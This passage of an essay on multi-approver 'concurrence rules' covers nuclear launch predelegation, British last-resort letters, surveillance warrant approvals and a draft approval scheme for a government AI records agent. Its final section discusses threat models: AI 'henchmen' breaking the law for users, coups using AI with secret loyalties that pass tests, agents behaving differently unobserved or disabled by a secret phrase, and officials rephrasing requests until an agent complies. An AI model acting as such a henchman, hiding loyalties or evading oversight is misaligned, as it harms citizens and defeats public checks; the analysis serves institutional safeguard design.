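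Eisenhower tightened the wording himself because he worried that a commander might assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". But the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear attacks on forces overseas from conventional ones. If Soviet-bloc troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war "on his own initiative", but Kennedy left the instructions in place.

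Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reports that later orders, code-named Furtherance, called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The orders applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. In effect, they treated a missing president as if he had chosen the largest possible response. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders, and he agreed. The changes allowed commanders to make a limited response against the appropriate country and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

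The last known permission to use nuclear weapons without first reaching civilian leaders belonged to the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, and ended in 1992. According to *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), the commander had to try repeatedly to contact those leaders, and could use only low-yield defensive weapons over American or Canadian territory or waters. American submarine crews could technically launch on their own, whatever their orders allowed, until their coded control system was complete in 1997.

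Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits" of predelegation. The benefits had also shrunk, because improved warning systems and communications gave the president a better chance of deciding in time. Knight-Boyle concludes that predelegation eventually ended altogether, but Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether some form of it survived. American law still allows a president to bring it back.

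### The British letters of last resort

In Britain, only the prime minister can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Shortly after taking office, each prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. The commander is to open it if an attack has destroyed the government. Gower explains in *United Kingdom* (2019) that only the prime minister knows what the letters contain. An enemy therefore cannot rule out retaliation, even if the prime minister has forbidden it.

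The options offered to past prime ministers reportedly included retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Outsiders are unlikely to learn which they chose. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that in July 2026 the Ministry of Defence said it had no documents on these options. It had previously said that it does not keep letters after a new prime minister replaces them.

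The submarines have no permissive action links and carry everything they need to launch, so the letter only has to supply the authority. Before opening it, the commander must complete what Gower describes as a complex and exhaustive process that takes a considerable time. A hidden submarine has time to wait, unlike an air defense commander facing approaching bombers. To trick a submarine commander into opening the letter, an attacker would have to imitate a country's destruction for as long as the checks lasted, which is much harder than cutting one communications link for an hour.

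The letter's weakness is that its writer has to decide before the war begins, without knowing who will attack or why. A court that approved an AI agent's emergency powers in advance would have the same problem, because it would not have seen the evidence of the emergency. The court could reduce the risk by approving only a narrow act under specific conditions, such as disconnecting a ministry's computers after an independent security team confirms a break-in.

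### When silence counts as an answer

The simplest policy is to treat an approver's silence past the deadline as refusal. An attacker can then block an act by keeping enough approvers from answering, perhaps by cutting a court's internet connection or starting a crisis on a holiday.

Treating silence as consent after a deadline prevents people from blocking an act by stalling, but it also lets an attacker force an act by causing silence. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker who has captured one approver and keeps two others offline gets the three approvals required. The attacker might also flood the approvers with harmless requests so they do not reach the harmful one before its deadline.

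In the earlier 3-of-5 example, where silence counted as refusal, an attacker had a 0.86% chance of forcing an act and a 5.8% chance of blocking one. Counting silence as consent swaps the two figures.

It also doesn't reduce the number of approvers the designer needs. With silence as refusal, withstanding f captures and s silences takes at least 2f + s + 1 approvers, by the earlier limits. With silence as consent, the threshold must satisfy

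$$f + s + 1 \le k \le n - f$$

which takes just as many. The policies differ in what happens when an attacker silences more people than the designer expected: the first blocks a legitimate act, and the second may force a harmful one. Silence should therefore count as refusal for any act that officials cannot undo. Consent by deadline is more suitable when they can easily reverse the act and waiting would do more harm.

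### Successors

Another option is to keep the threshold and replace the missing approver. The United States has a legal order of presidential succession, and since 1980 one official in that order has stayed away from events such as the State of the Union address so that a single attack cannot kill everyone in it. A British prime minister can appoint up to three nuclear deputies, and keeping their names secret makes them harder to target. Lewis and Tertrais report that Britain suspended this practice after the Cold War and restored it in 2001.

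An attacker can exploit succession by silencing an honest approver whose successor is captured. Suppose an office has one holder and two deputies, each with an independent 10% chance of being captured. An attacker who can silence any of them has a 27% chance of reaching a captured approver, compared with 10% if the office has no deputies.

Unclear succession can also lead to conflicting orders. Notes from a March 1964 meeting between President Johnson and the Joint Chiefs show nuclear authority passing from the president to the vice president, and then to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. The vice presidency was vacant, and Burr points out that the speaker of the House was legally next in line. If Johnson had died in an attack, the speaker and McNamara might both have claimed the right to give orders.

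A concurrence rule should therefore specify in advance the order of succession and when a successor's authority ends. It should also require each successor to come from the same institution as the approver they replace. If an executive official could stand in for an absent judge, the executive would control two approvals and have a reason to keep the judge away.

### Emergency rules

A rule can also require fewer approvals during an emergency, but an attacker may then declare an emergency to take advantage of this. Suppose a 4-of-5 rule drops to 2 of 5 in an emergency, and any two approvers can declare one. An attacker who captures two approvers can then always meet the rule. In general, the attacker only needs to capture enough approvers to meet the larger of two thresholds, one for declaring an emergency and one for acting during it.

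Requiring four approvals for the declaration would fix this but make the emergency rule pointless, because four approvers who can respond can approve the act itself. The declaration needs to depend on something else, such as evidence from people who cannot approve the act. For example, an electricity grid operator might have to confirm a blackout before the threshold for restarting power stations drops.

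According to Lewis and Tertrais, Russia's last-resort launch system, Perimetr, lets officers give the launch order only if three conditions are met: the leadership has switched the system on, detonations on Russian territory have been confirmed, and all contact with political and military leaders has been lost. Cutting communications would meet only the last condition, although an attacker might also try to fake evidence of an explosion.

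Another approach lets one official act immediately and has others review the decision later, as some laws on urgent warrants do. An attacker can exploit this by doing something the reviewers cannot reverse. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* describes a February 1957 text that required commanders to report any nuclear use to the president immediately. The report might have prevented a second strike after the first, which the president could not have undone.

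Later review works better for an act such as freezing a bank account. If the reviewers do not approve the freeze by a deadline, the bank's system can lift it automatically, so their silence counts as refusal. The rule should also limit how many acts can await review at once. Otherwise, an AI agent might freeze thousands of accounts before anyone reviewed the first.

### Many approvals to start, one to pause

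A designer can require many approvals to start an irreversible act but let any one approver pause it. Suppose a ministry's agent needs four of five approvals to delete a database, and any approver can pause the deletion. An attacker who captures four approvers still has to deceive or silence the fifth. Lewis and Tertrais quote an account of a similar imbalance in China's launch procedures, where several steps need at least two officers but any step that fails verification aborts the launch.

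This arrangement assumes that pausing is harmless. If the agent is closing a security hole while an intruder copies medical records, each minute of delay may expose more patients. If it is moving those records to a new system, stopping halfway might leave doctors unable to find them in either the old system or the new one. In a nuclear attack, even a short pause could prevent retaliation. When stopping could do more lasting harm than continuing, a pause should require several approvals. The agent should also finish any step that would be dangerous to leave incomplete.

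To stop one captured approver from pausing an act forever, the rule can make each pause expire unless a quorum renews it, and let each approver pause a given act only once. Without the second limit, the captured approver could start a new pause whenever the old one ended.

A sensible number of approvals for renewing a pause is n − k + 1, because that many people could block the act anyway by refusing to approve it. Under the 4-of-5 rule, this is two. If a pause lasts three days, one captured approver can delay the deletion for three days but cannot extend the pause alone. An honest approver who suspects fraud has the same three days to persuade one colleague to help renew the pause.

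Approvals must also stay valid through a pause. If a pause can last three days, the seven-day minimum in the earlier example becomes ten. Otherwise, a captured approver could use a single pause to make the others' approvals expire, and everyone would have to start again.

An attacker could instead try to cut an honest objector off from the other approvers and wait for the pause to end. For the most serious acts, a rule could let the agent resume only after k approvers had seen the objection and approved again. A captured approver would still have no permanent veto, but approvers who stayed silent during the pause could again block a legitimate act.

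## Laws that already require two authorities to agree

Governments have used concurrence rules for decades, mostly to control spying. These rules have produced official counts of approvals and refusals, and a few audits of the approved requests.

### The British double lock

Under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister who decides that MI5 may tap someone's phone must then get the approval of a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. This "double lock" is in effect a 2-of-2 rule. It also covers hacking into phones and computers, which the Act calls equipment interference, although a chief officer takes the minister's place when the police do it.

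The commissioner reviews whether the warrant is necessary on a permitted ground, such as national security, and whether the intrusion is proportionate to its aim. The Act requires commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review, under which a court considers whether an official's decision was lawful, not whether the court would have made the same one. A commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons.

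The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to decide instead. This helps correct a commissioner's mistake, but also helps an attacker who has captured the minister. If each judge has an independent 10% chance of being captured, the attacker's chance of finding at least one captured judge rises from 10% to 19%.

In traditional judicial review, a court upholds any decision that a reasonable official could make. Computer Weekly's *Regulator takes tougher line than expected on surveillance warrants* reports that in 2018 the commissioner's office, IPCO, rejected that approach and chose to examine necessity and proportionality more closely. But the judges would still give ministers a "very wide margin of judgment" on foreign policy and national security aims.

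IPCO also told applicants to disclose anything that might undermine their case, such as credible evidence that the target is not a legitimate subject of interest. Nobody else is likely to raise it, because the target doesn't know about the application.

Ministers cannot dismiss a judicial commissioner for refusing to approve a warrant. The prime minister appoints commissioners for three-year terms, and removing one generally takes a vote of both houses of Parliament. Commissioners are less protected from budget cuts, which can leave them less time to review each warrant. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the home secretary, who is one of the ministers the commissioners check, cut the office's budget by about 4% for 2025/26, to £15.31 million. IPCO had recently reduced both the number of commissioners and the days they work.

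Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, all of them in the categories below.

| Application | Considered | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Targeted equipment interference | 3,036 | 8 | 0.26% |
| Large sets of personal data | 159 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 | 2.1% |

According to IPCO's report for 2025, published on October 29, 2026, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ has lost track of thousands of memory sticks, disks and other devices, some of which may hold data obtained under the Act (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). A commissioner who approves a warrant can judge whether an agency should collect someone's messages, but somebody else has to check later what the agency did with them.

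#### Urgent warrants

If the need is urgent, the minister can issue a warrant alone. A commissioner must then approve or refuse it by the end of the third working day after the day of issue. A warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter could run for a week before anyone had to review it, because Good Friday, the weekend and Easter Monday don't count. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the government temporarily extended the limit to nine working days.

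If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the minister cannot appeal. The agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can, and the commissioner may order it to destroy what it collected. But anything the agency did before the refusal remains lawful, and officers may still remember what was in the destroyed material.

In 2024, 264 of the 3,058 approved interception warrants (about 9%) were urgent, as were 565 of the 3,028 approved warrants for equipment interference, or hacking (about 19%). Urgent warrants begin under a 1-of-1 rule, so this exception covered a substantial share of hacking warrants. The figures don't show whether officials abused the procedure, since kidnappings and similar emergencies can justify it.

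### American surveillance orders

The United States has used a similar rule since 1978, when Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. To wiretap a suspected spy inside the country, the government normally needs an order from a special court that meets in secret.

The Act gives each approver a different job. A senior national security official, such as the director of the FBI, certifies that the government is seeking foreign intelligence and cannot reasonably get it by ordinary investigation. The attorney general approves the application. A judge then decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. If the target is an American, the judge also checks the official's certification, but can reject it only if it is clearly wrong.

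The official, the attorney general and the judge must all agree, but the president can remove the first two. Those two therefore belong to the same fail-prone set, and only the judge is outside it.

In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance immediately, but must inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. Congress extended this limit from the original 24 hours to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. If the judge refuses, the surveillance stops and the government generally cannot use what it learned as evidence. That removes some of the benefit of acting without good grounds, but an agency that wanted information rather than evidence already has it.

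From 1979 to 2012, the court approved nearly 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen. More detailed figures published by the federal courts, however, show that judges modified or denied about a quarter of applications in 2018. Of 1,318 applications, they granted 985 as proposed, modified 261, denied 42 in part and denied 30 in full. These figures cover several kinds of surveillance and, unlike a count of formal refusals, include some applications that the government withdrew after learning that a judge would not approve them.

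### What a low refusal rate shows

IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) presents a low refusal rate as a sign that applicants prepare their cases carefully and commissioners review them rigorously. Critics often treat a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping.

The refusal rate alone cannot settle this. Suppose officials draft 10,000 requests, 500 of them weak. If they expect a strict judge, they might repair 490 before submitting all 10,000, and the judge might refuse 8 of the 10 that are still weak. If they expect a lax judge, they might repair none, and the judge might again refuse 8. The refusal rate is 0.08% in both cases, but 2 weak requests are approved in the first and 492 in the second.

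Counting the requests that reviewers send back, as well as those they reject, helps show how often they withhold approval. IPCO's staff, not its judges, decide most police requests for communications data, which show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. In 2024 the staff made 320,539 decisions, rejecting only 65 requests but sending back 29,129 (9%) for more work. Counting only rejections would miss more than 99% of the cases in which the staff declined to approve a request as it stood.

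Some of those repairs were substantial. Of the reasons the staff recorded, 18% were that the applicant hadn't shown the request was necessary, and 12% were that the applicant hadn't shown it was proportionate. Another 10% concerned dates and times. But an applicant may reword a returned request without making it less intrusive, so even a count of repairs doesn't show how much surveillance the review prevented.

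EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) reports that 349,097 requests were submitted to IPCO in 2025 and 316,961 were authorized. The number authorized was about 91% of the number submitted, up from 89% the year before.

The evidence is weaker for the double lock itself. Commissioners asked applicants for clarification in 93 cases in 2024, and most of those applicants then supplied enough information or revised the request. These cases were seven times as common as refusals, but made up only about 1% of the roughly 7,200 applications in the categories where commissioners could refuse. If weak requests were being repaired, most of the repairs must have happened before the applications reached a commissioner, and these figures don't cover that stage.

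Judges and their staff in the American court appear to ask more questions. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September 2013 had changed substantively because of the court's inquiries or actions. This is good evidence that judges didn't simply sign whatever arrived, though it doesn't show that the remaining three quarters deserved approval.

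#### Checking the files behind approved requests

An audit can test that directly by comparing approved requests with the evidence behind them. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications that judges had approved to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI had not told the judges, for example, that another American agency had approved Page as a contact for several years, which offered an innocent explanation for some of his dealings with Russians. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source", and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

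The inspector general sampled 29 other applications to see whether the Page case was exceptional. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file that supports every factual statement in an application. Four of the files were missing, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25 applications they could check. The Justice Department and the FBI eventually told the court that the 29 applications contained 209 errors, but considered only four of them material.

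If that judgment was right, most of the targets would have qualified for surveillance anyway. But the departments were assessing their own mistakes. The audit suggests that a judge may read every page and ask good questions, yet still approve a request because the file leaves something out. Neither side of the argument about rubber-stamping usually considers this problem.

British commissioners face the same risk. In 2023 the foreign secretary denied the Investigatory Powers Commissioner access to some documents, the first time a public authority had done so, and the government released them only in September 2024. The commissioner's inspectors do check records afterward. In one 2024 case, they found that the prison service had obtained an authorization for intrusive surveillance although its application did not clearly describe the planned conduct, the equipment or where it would go. A minister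 had reportedly received a spoken briefing instead, so the failure may have been the minister's rather than a judge's.

IPCO carried out 393 inspections that year, but these mainly test how public authorities use their powers. They are weaker evidence about the commissioners, because IPCO employs the inspectors and also supports the commissioners. A better test would give a random sample of approved warrants, with the complete files, to outside judges who did not know the original decision. If those judges would have refused far more than the commissioners did, the low refusal rate would look much less reassuring.

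### A second signature for nuclear first use

No comparable law applies to the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed one for first use, meaning a U.S. launch before an enemy has used nuclear weapons. The defense secretary would have to certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal.

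A lawyer with access to the president would then answer the legal question that Harold Hering raised. The rule would offer less protection against a determined president, who can dismiss both officials, though not instantly or in secret. It would be weaker still if the law accepted any acting attorney general, because the president could keep replacing the officeholder until someone agreed.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further. Their Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. They introduced it in 2016 and again in January 2025, after earlier versions failed to become law.

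| | Betts and Waxman | Markey and Lieu |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree with the president | The defense secretary and the attorney general | Both houses of Congress |
| What they decide | Whether the order is valid and legal | Whether to go to war and allow a nuclear first strike |
| Can the president replace them? | Yes | No |
| Likely time needed | Minutes or hours | Days or longer |

#### Delay and the meaning of first use

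The most serious practical objection is delay. Suppose American intelligence finds an enemy fueling nuclear missiles for what seems to be an imminent launch. Striking first might save a city, but the attorney general might be on a plane and unreachable. If each official has a 10% chance of not responding, as assumed earlier, requiring both would hold up 19% of legitimate orders. Naming successors would reduce that figure but carry the risks described earlier. Congress probably could not act in time.

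Supporters can answer that most plausible first strikes would follow days or weeks of crisis, and that conventional weapons could destroy some urgent targets. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A country that adopts either rule reduces its chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, but accepts some chance of failing to strike an enemy that really was about to attack. Allies may also worry, because the United States has long kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend them.

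The boundary of "first use" is also unclear. If radar shows incoming missiles but none has exploded, a response might count as first use under one definition and retaliation under another. The 2017 version of the Markey–Lieu bill let the president determine whether the enemy had launched first, so the person it restrained would also have decided when it applied. Later versions relied on confirmation from the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which is safer provided they can see the warning data themselves.

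#### Unelected officials and the commander in chief

Voters choose the president but not the attorney general, so giving the attorney general a veto can look undemocratic. The objection is weaker if the law limits the attorney general to the legal question. An attorney general who thought a strike lawful but foolish would then have to certify it. In practice, legal and policy judgments would be hard to separate, because deciding whether a strike is proportionate involves predicting deaths and military benefits. The Markey–Lieu bill avoids this problem by giving the decision to elected legislators, who would take longer to make it.

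Opponents also argue that because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, Congress cannot make his military orders depend on a subordinate's agreement. Supporters reply that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to make rules for the armed forces. Their case is stronger for a first nuclear strike than for an order in the middle of a battle, because a first strike could begin a war.

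The Betts–Waxman version may now be legally weaker than the Markey–Lieu bill. It would let an official who uses executive power overrule the president, which is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Slaughter* that such officials must answer to the president. A requirement that Congress authorize a war does not raise that difficulty. No court has ruled on either proposal, and a court might well refuse to decide such a case.

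### Who may hold a veto under the US Constitution

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled out giving the legislature's approval to one house, or to a small committee that could meet quickly. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, as the law allowed. The same law let either house of Congress reverse the suspension, and the House of Representatives did so.

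The Court held that the House's vote was a legislative act because it changed Chadha's legal rights. Legislation has to pass both houses and then go to the president to sign or veto, so a vote by one house or a committee is not enough.

Committees still exercise something like a veto. After *Chadha*, President Reagan said that his administration would ignore a requirement for NASA to get approval from the appropriations committees before exceeding certain spending limits. The House committee then threatened to remove NASA's permission to exceed the limits at all. NASA's administrator offered to keep seeking the committees' approval under an informal agreement. NASA had no legal duty to do this, but it depended on the committees for the next year's funding.

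Courts face different limits. Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court has long understood to exclude advisory opinions. In 1793, the justices declined to answer President Washington's questions about America's duties as a neutral country. A rule that asked a court general questions about whether a future policy would be lawful would probably fail for the same reason. Federal courts also can't issue decisions that the executive may revise, so a rule requiring a judge's approval can't let the executive override a refusal.

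Courts have allowed warrants under these limits, even though only the government appears before the judge. The judge applies a legal standard to a particular target and set of facts, and the order has immediate legal effect. A concurrence rule would work much like a warrant if it required a court's approval for a specific search or seizure, but not if it required approval for a budget or a troop movement.

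#### Forms that remain

| Form | Who has to agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | An executive official and a judge | Suits only particular cases with a legal test |
| Ban until a new law permits the act | Both houses and, normally, the president | Slow |
| Notice to Congress and a waiting period | Nobody outside the executive | Congress must pass a law to stop the act |
| Condition on funds | Congress, when it provides the money | Officials may spend first and argue later |
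| Executive co-signer | Two executive officials | The president can usually dismiss the second |

A ban that only a new law can lift comes closest to the legislative veto that *Chadha* forbids. Either house can keep the ban in place by doing nothing, which is constitutional because Congress created the ban by an ordinary law. The main difficulty is passing that law, because a president who expects the ban to restrain him can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each house.

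When a law imposes a waiting period instead of a ban, Congress must act to stop the executive rather than to permit it. In May 2019, the Trump administration declared an emergency, on its own judgment, to skip the usual congressional review period for arms sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions to block sales, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Majorities in both houses were therefore not enough to stop the sales. Under a ban, either house could have stopped them by withholding its approval.

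An agency can break a condition on its funds. In 2014, the law barred the Defense Department from spending money to transfer prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay unless it notified congressional committees 30 days in advance. Although the law divided the authority to make a transfer, the department could still carry one out alone, and it sent five Taliban prisoners to Qatar in exchange for a captured American soldier without giving that notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that this was illegal, but by then the prisoners had gone.

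### Constitutions that allow other combinations

Other countries can give vetoes to bodies that the United States cannot. The German government generally needs the approval of a single house, the Bundestag, before sending armed forces into operations abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed this requirement in 1994. In an emergency, the government may deploy troops first, but it must then promptly seek approval and withdraw them if the Bundestag refuses.

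Canada's Supreme Court can answer legal questions that the federal government refers to it, without waiting for a lawsuit. In 1998, it advised on whether Quebec could secede unilaterally. Under a Canadian concurrence rule, the government could therefore ask the court whether a whole program is legal before it begins, although the court's answer to a general question might not cover the facts of each later act.

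Canada also has a double lock for some intelligence activities. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, reviews whether a minister's conclusions are reasonable before an authorization takes effect. The commissioner's 2025 report lists 14 decisions, the most in any year since the post began in 2019. The commissioner publishes the decisions, so outsiders can examine the reasoning as well as the number of refusals. In one urgent case, the commissioner issued the decision first and the reasons later, which saves time without letting the minister act alone, as long as the commissioner can be reached.

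## Writing a concurrence rule for a government AI agent

A president who wants to turn the government against political opponents needs tax officials to open audits, investigators to gather evidence, and prosecutors to bring charges. Any of them might refuse, on principle or for fear of prison. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, describes this reliance on an imperfectly loyal workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny and warns that AI agents could weaken it.

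The article uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their users loyally and break the law whenever doing so would benefit those users. Such an agent can't go to prison, and its victims may have nobody to sue. In one example, an AI prison warden forges a medical note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden for damages, but an AI warden is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the staff it deceived meant no harm, and the state itself may be immune.

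Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, each of whom independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If copies of one agent with the same 5% chance of refusing do the work instead, they will probably respond in the same way, so the order goes through about 95% of the time. Real officials are a weaker check than this suggests, because they influence one another and a leader can replace the ones who refuse.

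Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take the argument further in *AI-Enabled Coups*, arguing that a leader who replaced soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems could seize power with very little human support, even in an established democracy. They also warn that developers could build systems that have secret loyalties and still pass security tests. Nobody has carried out a coup like this, so the argument depends on how capable and widely used such systems become.

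Anthropic gives similar reasoning in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, its AI model. Illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people to cooperate, so Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic makes the request. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and a government might use a specialized one.

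### Where to put the check

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) imagines an agent that combines records from many agencies with purchased data, intelligence and security camera footage. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It might find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could also use it to examine its opponents systematically and ignore its allies, and a defendant would find it very hard to prove selective prosecution.

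A government could check this agent's power in the agent itself, when it approves the agent for use, or each time the agent acts.

#### Refusal by the agent

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents in sensitive government jobs should refuse illegal orders, and that the government should have to show that they do before using them. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress make this a condition of funding. This refusal is a check that works at the agent's own speed and covers every step it takes, including those too small for anyone to review.

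It is hard to build, however, because current training methods don't guarantee that an agent will follow any particular set of rules. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an agent behaves as well unobserved as it does in tests, or that no secret phrase turns off its legal limits.

The agent also needs a way to decide what is legal. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, provided it ignores the possibility of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely to reach a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on. The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and it is an open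 question whether Congress could require agents to disregard them.

Even a reliable agent counts as only one approver, and an official can keep asking it. If the agent wrongly accepts an illegal order 1% of the time and each rewording is an independent attempt, an official who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A human subordinate would probably report the official long before the hundredth attempt. Refusals should therefore go automatically to someone outside the official's control.

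#### Approval of each deployment

Under O'Keefe's later proposal, Congress would ban AI from a list of "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and prosecutions. To use an agent for one of these, the president would submit a detailed description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and its permitted users. Congress would then negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law approving that system. Narrow AI tools would be exempt. Development and testing would be too, because agencies need a working prototype before they can describe the system.

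The approval could expire after a fixed period and become void if the government broke any of its conditions. Employees who deliberately used an unapproved agent would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who deliberately helped them. O'Keefe compares the process to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. If one agent can do the work of a department, its design may matter as much as who runs the department.

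Congress can consider the whole system in this way, including qualities that are hard to write into a general law. But it would not see what happens afterward. If Congress passed a law approving the records agent for finding fraud, it would not know from that law whose records the agent later searched.

#### Concurrence on each act

A rule that requires approval for each act fills that gap, because a judge can examine the particular search and the reasons for it. But each approval takes time, and a judge who sees one search at a time can't easily assess the agent as a whole. So for the records agent, it makes sense for Congress to approve the system and for judges to approve its most intrusive searches. The agent's own refusals would be a useful check on less intrusive searches, as long as nobody relied on them alone.

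### A draft rule for the records agent

Suppose the Justice Department wants to find people who told mortgage lenders that they earned at least twice the income on their tax returns. The agent would have to join tax records with mortgage applications and produce a list of names. The table shows which of the agent's actions need approval under a draft rule.

| Act | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
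| Searching one agency's records for that agency's own work | Nobody outside the agency |
| Searching joined records about one named person | A senior prosecutor and one judge |
| Searching joined records for unknown suspects | A senior prosecutor and two of three judges |
| Arresting or charging someone | Human officials under existing law, never the agent |
| Using a new or altered agent | Congress and the president by law, then the judges who approve its first search |

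The agencies already hold these records, so investigators may not need a warrant to look at them. Congress would have to require a judge's approval and set a legal test for it. The prosecutor might have to show evidence that a specified type of crime was taking place and that no narrower search would find it. The judge should reject an application to find "anyone who has broken the law".

A court clerk would draw the three judges at random from those with life tenure. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend a similar panel because if one judge's ruling could change how every government agent interprets the law, that judge's mistakes and personal philosophy would have enormous effects.

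Congress has no vote on individual searches because *Chadha* established that neither a committee nor a single house can have one. That leaves the executive and the courts. Each is a fail-prone set, and when two such sets include every approver, no rule can prevent both forcing and blocking. The draft accepts blocking because investigators can still look for mortgage fraud as they did before they had the agent.

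#### What each approver checks

The prosecutor signs a statement that the application is factually accurate and includes anything that weakens the case. The judges decide whether the search meets the legal test. To do this, they need an estimate of how many people the search will name. They also need a description of the search, which software separate from the agent generates using the agent's actual commands. They should also hear from an independent lawyer who argues against the application, since the people in the records don't know about it.

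The judges should refuse any search limited to a list of people chosen by the prosecutor, unless there are grounds for suspecting each person on it. Otherwise the prosecutor could apply a reasonable test for fraud only to donors to the opposing party.

A search of the whole population doesn't remove this danger. Suppose it finds 5,000 suspects, 200 of whom are donors to the opposition, and the department has time to pursue 100 cases. If prosecutors can pick freely, they can choose 100 donors, all of them genuine suspects. A random draw of 100 would include about four donors. The application should therefore state in advance how prosecutors will choose, either by lot or by a measurable criterion such as the amount of money involved.

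#### Timing, pauses and emergencies

When a search is for unknown suspects, the judges have five days to respond, and the agent waits two more days before starting. Each approval covers a single search and lasts ten days, which leaves room for one three-day pause. If a judge doesn't answer within two days, the clerk draws another judge. Silence never counts as consent, because a search can't be undone once an investigator has seen the results.

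Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, a commentary by the attorney Arthur Sidney, argues that agencies should decide who can stop an AI system before they start using it. Someone who sees a problem should not have to go through legal, procurement and technical reviews before the system can be stopped. Under the draft, any of the three judges, the prosecutor or the inspector general of an agency that holds the records can pause a search once, for three days. Requiring the inspector general's approval would add little protection because the president can dismiss inspectors general, but the power to pause a search can help even if the inspector general gets only one chance to use it.

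If someone's life is in immediate danger, a prosecutor can search the joined records of a named person without prior approval. The prosecutor must notify a judge at the time of the search, and the system locks the results after 24 hours unless the judge approves. No more than ten of these searches can await review at once. The rule has no emergency procedure for finding unknown suspects or altering the agent.

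### Testing the draft

| Test | What happens | Does the rule work? |
|---|---|---|
| Captured executive | The prosecutor still needs two of three judges | Yes, unless the judges are captured or deceived |
| Captured court | Two captured judges can block a search but cannot start one | Partly |
| Silent court | The clerk draws new judges, and the search is late | Mostly |
| Deceived court | The search goes ahead | No |
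| Executive orders a search and the court orders a stop | The search stops | Yes, if the records systems enforce the court's order |
| Executive replaces or retrains the agent | The search goes ahead without the judges | No |

If the executive is captured, the prosecutor's signature provides no protection, so only the judges can stop an improper application. As in the earlier 2-of-3 example, an attacker with a 10% chance of capturing each judge would succeed 2.8% of the time. Two captured judges can block one application, but the clerk draws a new panel for the next one. The department's only remedy for a refusal should be an appeal, so that it can't resubmit the same application until it gets judges it likes.

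Deception is a more serious weakness because all three judges see the same application. The opposing lawyer and the independent description of the search should help, as would regular audits like the inspector general's check of the FBI's surveillance applications. An audit comes too late for the people already searched, but it gives prosecutors a reason to be careful next time.

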